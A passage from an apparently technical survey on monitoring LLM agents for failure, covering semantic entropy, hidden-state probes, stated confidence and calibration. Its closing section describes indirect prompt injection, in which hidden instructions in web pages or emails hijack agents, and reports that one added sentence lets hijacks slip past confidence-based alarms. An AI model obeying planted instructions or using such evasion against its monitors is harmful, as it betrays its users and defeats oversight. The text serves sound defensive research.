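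Small errors also add up. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 20-step task with probability $0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$ and a 50-step task with probability 0.36, if its errors are independent and it never recovers from one. Both assumptions matter. If all the errors fall in the same 2% of runs, the 20-step task succeeds 98% of the time, and if no run contains more than one error, it succeeds only 60% of the time. If errors are independent but the agent has an independent 50% chance of repairing each one, it succeeds about 82% of the time. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found that errors at different steps were correlated in real runs of four models. Accurate confidence at each step is therefore not enough to predict how likely the whole task is to succeed, so a signal has to be tested against task outcomes.

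### Sampling several answers

Training several large language models for the same job is usually too expensive, so a substitute for ensemble disagreement is to sample several answers from one model and measure how much they differ in meaning. Kuhn and colleagues proposed one such measure, semantic entropy, in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it in *Nature* in 2024 to detect made-up answers. It first groups answers that mean the same thing. In its simplest form, it then applies the same entropy formula as the robot monitor FIPER, with groups of answers in place of bins of action values. If an agent attempts a question eight times and gives one answer six times and another twice, the entropy is 0.56. If all eight answers differ, it is 2.08. If the agent makes the same mistake every time, the entropy is zero, so the measure misses the error, just as ensemble disagreement misses an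 error that all the members share.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested web-search agents on difficult questions from the benchmark BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart and Humanity's Last Exam. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.84 for two open models, Qwen3.5-122B and GLM-4.7. Their main results do not compare semantic entropy with task length.

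This signal gives no early warning, because it requires eight finished runs. It also gives all eight runs the same score, so it can identify questions the agent tends to fail but not which runs fail. These limits matter less to a team looking for brittle regions before release, because the team can run each task eight times in advance. It also doesn't need to know which answers are correct.

*Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) measures uncertainty before each step as the entropy over the agent's possible next actions, which are calling one of 16 tools or replying to the user. The model's token probabilities give the chance that it starts a tool call, and the probabilities of the tool names divide this chance among the tools. This takes no extra sampling and avoids a problem with entropy over all tokens, which is high in free-form reasoning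 and very low in fixed formatting, whatever the agent is about to do. But action entropy drifts as a conversation gets longer, so the study compares each step with the same step of an undisturbed run, which a monitor in real use would not have.

### Classifiers trained on hidden states

The closest counterpart to a value estimate is a probe, a classifier that predicts success from the model's hidden state. Like the trained detector that *SAFE* tested on robots, a probe needs labelled examples of failed runs, so it isn't strictly attack-free.

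In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes for three small models on TextCraft, where the agent crafts items by following recipes, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They recorded 800 runs for each pairing of model and benchmark, trained a separate probe for each round of interaction, and tested the probes on tasks left out of training. On TextCraft, the AUROC after the first round was 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. On WebShop, the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 after one round to 0.90 after three, while the probes for Llama-3.2-3B were of little use until after the second round.

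The probes were compared with a baseline that used only visible behaviour, including the length of the text so far, token probabilities and error messages. Both monitors had to let about 95% of successful runs finish. By stopping runs that seemed bound to fail, the probe saved 42% of the generated tokens for Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft, and the baseline saved 25%. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, the probe saved 42% and the baseline saved 10%.

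These results seem to show that hidden states reveal early on that a run is going wrong. But a probe, like a robot monitor, can also score well just by recognising which tasks are hard. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate this with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt the failure rate of its task has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, although it never looks at a run. Within either task all attempts have the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. In general,

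$$A_{\text{all}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{across}},$$

where $w$ is the share of pairs in which the same model attempted the same task both times. In the example $w$ is 18%, but in their large data sets it was below 0.07%. An AUROC over all runs therefore contains almost no information about whether a signal can distinguish good and bad attempts at one task.

The table shows their results for about 80,000 runs of a programming agent built on three Llama models.

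| Information used | AUROC over all runs | AUROC within the same task |
|---|---|---|
| The task's failure rate, nothing about the run | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Behaviour in the first 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Behaviour in the first 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Behaviour in the first 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Behaviour in the first 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |

They then tested probes on two newer models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, using ten attempts at each of 500 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. The probes read the hidden state after one, three, five or ten turns. Within tasks, the probes were near chance, with an average AUROC of 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Across all Laguna-XS.2 runs, a baseline that used only length beat the best probe's AUROC by 0.03 to 0.09, though it was also at chance within tasks. The experiment could have missed a weak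 signal, but for Laguna-XS.2 it largely rules out a within-task AUROC above about 0.55.

The AUROCs that Ruan and colleagues report combine runs of different tasks, so their probes may have been partly detecting which tasks were hard. Their agents were also much weaker, which may matter. In a data set with 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that failures within a task were harder to predict for more capable models. The AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model, but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Good results from small models may therefore not carry over to the agents that companies use today.

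This is a problem for stopping failing runs early. In one of their simulations, stopping runs became worthwhile only at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93. It is less of a problem for mapping brittle regions, because the aim there is to find the tasks on which an agent often fails. Hidden states would still need to find those tasks better than simpler information does. In the 17-model data set, each task's subject and difficulty label gave an AUROC of 0.83 over all runs, compared with 0.73 to 0.75 for predictors based on the agent's behaviour. Another model's record can also help predict which tasks an agent will fail. The success rates of Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the 500 tasks had a correlation of 0.86.

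Probes may be more useful for checking whether the agent's last action worked. *Claim Laundering* (2026) tested this on phone tasks, where the agent has to infer the result from a description of the screen. Probes had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that read only the text. A probe trained on only ten labelled episodes beat the model's own score. Catching a failed step immediately could keep errors from accumulating, even if the probe can't predict the outcome of the whole task.

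### Distance from successful runs

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, use a signal much like latent density. They record the hidden state just before each action and measure how far it is from the average over successful runs, using a simplified Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between activations. A run's score is the largest distance among its steps. Someone must identify the successful runs, but the method needs no examples of failure.

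They tested it on 660 runs of Llama-3.1-8B on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with these results:

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance in hidden-state space | 0.79 |
| The same distance, after removing the effect of length | 0.68 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Length of the text | 0.64 |
| Another language model's judgement of the run | 0.43 |

A long run has more chances to contain one unusual step, which may explain why the distance loses so much of its predictive value once run length is accounted for. The distance still adds some information beyond length. The score uses the whole run, so the experiment doesn't show how early in a run the distance rises.

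The agent also failed in 596 of the 660 runs. In most failures it gave up, often by handing the customer to a human. Only 11% of the failures contained an action that verifiably put the goal out of reach. Among failures without a tool error, the AUROC was 0.62. A better agent would make the alarms less reliable. If 5% of runs failed and the monitor flagged 10% of successful runs, only a quarter of its alarms would be correct. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using the distance to choose which runs a person should review first.

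### Asking the agent how confident it is

The simplest substitute for a value estimate is to ask the agent at every step how likely it is to succeed. This requires neither labelled failures nor access to the network's internals. Li and colleagues did this with five open models on their three sets of web-search questions. At the last step, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the runs, stated confidence and the four token-based signals they tested each averaged at most 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Combining the signals didn't help.

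They think the main reason is that agents keep changing direction. In 87% of BrowseComp runs, the agent explicitly abandoned one line of search for another, and did so 8.5 times per run on average. Its confidence halfway through often refers to an approach it later drops. Agents change course less often on TerminalBench 2.0, where they work in a computer's command line and their actions have lasting effects. There, the AUROC halfway through was 0.66 to 0.78 for three models. So when a warning comes depends partly on whether the agent can undo its mistakes.

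A signal that ranks runs well may still give badly wrong probabilities. Calibration error measures this by sorting predictions into groups of similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its success rate:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{success rate}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions are in group $b$. Halfway through, the agents claimed an average confidence of 77% but succeeded in 31% of runs, and the calibration error was 0.46. At the end it was still 0.34. A team therefore can't treat a stated 80% as an 80% chance of success. It would have to set its threshold from recorded outcomes, perhaps separately for different tools, since *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that calibration depends on the type of tool an agent uses.

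In runs of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), however, reports that a weak agent's confidence can become a reliable early signal if the agent is trained by comparing the confidence it states at each step with the eventual outcome. This method needs labelled outcomes, and the improvement may not extend to strong agents.

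### Did any signal predict what red teams found?

Red teams attack a system to find out how it fails. One of their main methods against language-model agents is indirect prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The attack succeeds if the agent follows those instructions instead of its user's.

No published study appears to have chosen a signal in advance and then checked whether it identified the tasks where a red team's attacks later succeeded. Existing experiments test whether a signal responds once the hidden instructions are already in the agent's input, which is an easier test to pass.

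In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) attacked agents built on nine open models in simulated banking tasks and succeeded in 82% to 100% of cases. Hijacked runs had higher entropy than normal ones, which suggests that uncertainty could help detect attacks. But the agents usually obeyed the hidden instructions almost at once, while the entropy gap widened as the runs went on, so much of the signal may come too late.

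A fixed threshold can also fail even if the signal ranks attacks well. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, tested language models that sort news articles by topic, a much simpler job than an agent's. Low confidence distinguished hijacked answers from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93. They set the threshold so that about 5% of clean articles would trigger an alarm. On the three general-purpose models, the alarm missed 36% to 73% of hijacks from a simple attack. Most normal answers have near-maximum confidence, so a threshold that flags only a few of them has to be low, and many hijacked answers score above it. When the attacker added a sentence meant to raise the model's confidence, the alarm missed 95% to 100% of hijacks.

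*The Agent Knew* (2026) comes closest to testing an agent with a signal fixed in advance. It trained a classifier on hidden states from one benchmark, then applied it unchanged to hidden-instruction attacks on another, AgentDojo. With a threshold that flagged 10% of harmless actions, the classifier flagged only 7% of hijacked actions for the model gpt-oss and 9% for Gemma-4. Flagging 10% of actions at random would have caught slightly more. After retraining on labelled attacks, the classifier flagged 88% and 89%. The hidden states clearly contained information that could identify hijacked actions, but extracting it required examples of the attack.

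Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five detectors on single prompts containing hidden instructions. They fixed all the detectors' scores before matching them with the attack results. Each AUROC below measures how well a detector distinguished attacks from the same 1,000 harmless prompts. The first figure is for a Qwen model and the second is for a Gemma model.

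| Detector | What its designers fitted it to | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Shifts of attention in artificial attacks | 0.95, 0.89 | 0.69, 0.64 |
| Exposure probe | Whether the agent had just read an attack | 0.87, 0.86 | 0.81, 0.62 |
| Role probe | Who wrote each part of a conversation | 0.82, 0.80 | 0.63, 0.76 |
| J-Lens probe | Clean and attacked prompts | 0.75, 0.52 | 0.85, 0.79 |
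| PIShield | Clean and attacked prompts | 0.64, 0.82 | 0.90, 0.98 |

The last two detectors responded more strongly to attacks that the model ignored than to those it followed. They are evidently better at recognising hidden instructions than at predicting whether the model will follow them. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that such probes also respond to harmless features of a conversation. Training them on carefully matched harmless examples reduced false alarms, but they then missed more attacks in new applications.

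The role probe is the most relevant to attack-free testing, because its training required no attacks. It learns to tell from hidden states whether text comes from the user, a tool, the model itself or the developer's instructions. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that attacks succeed more often when the model's hidden states represent the planted text as if it came from a more trusted source. This may explain why an agent obeys the planted text, and the probe distinguished successful attacks fairly well on both models. But it needs the planted text to produce a score, so it can flag an attack in progress but can't show beforehand which tasks are vulnerable.
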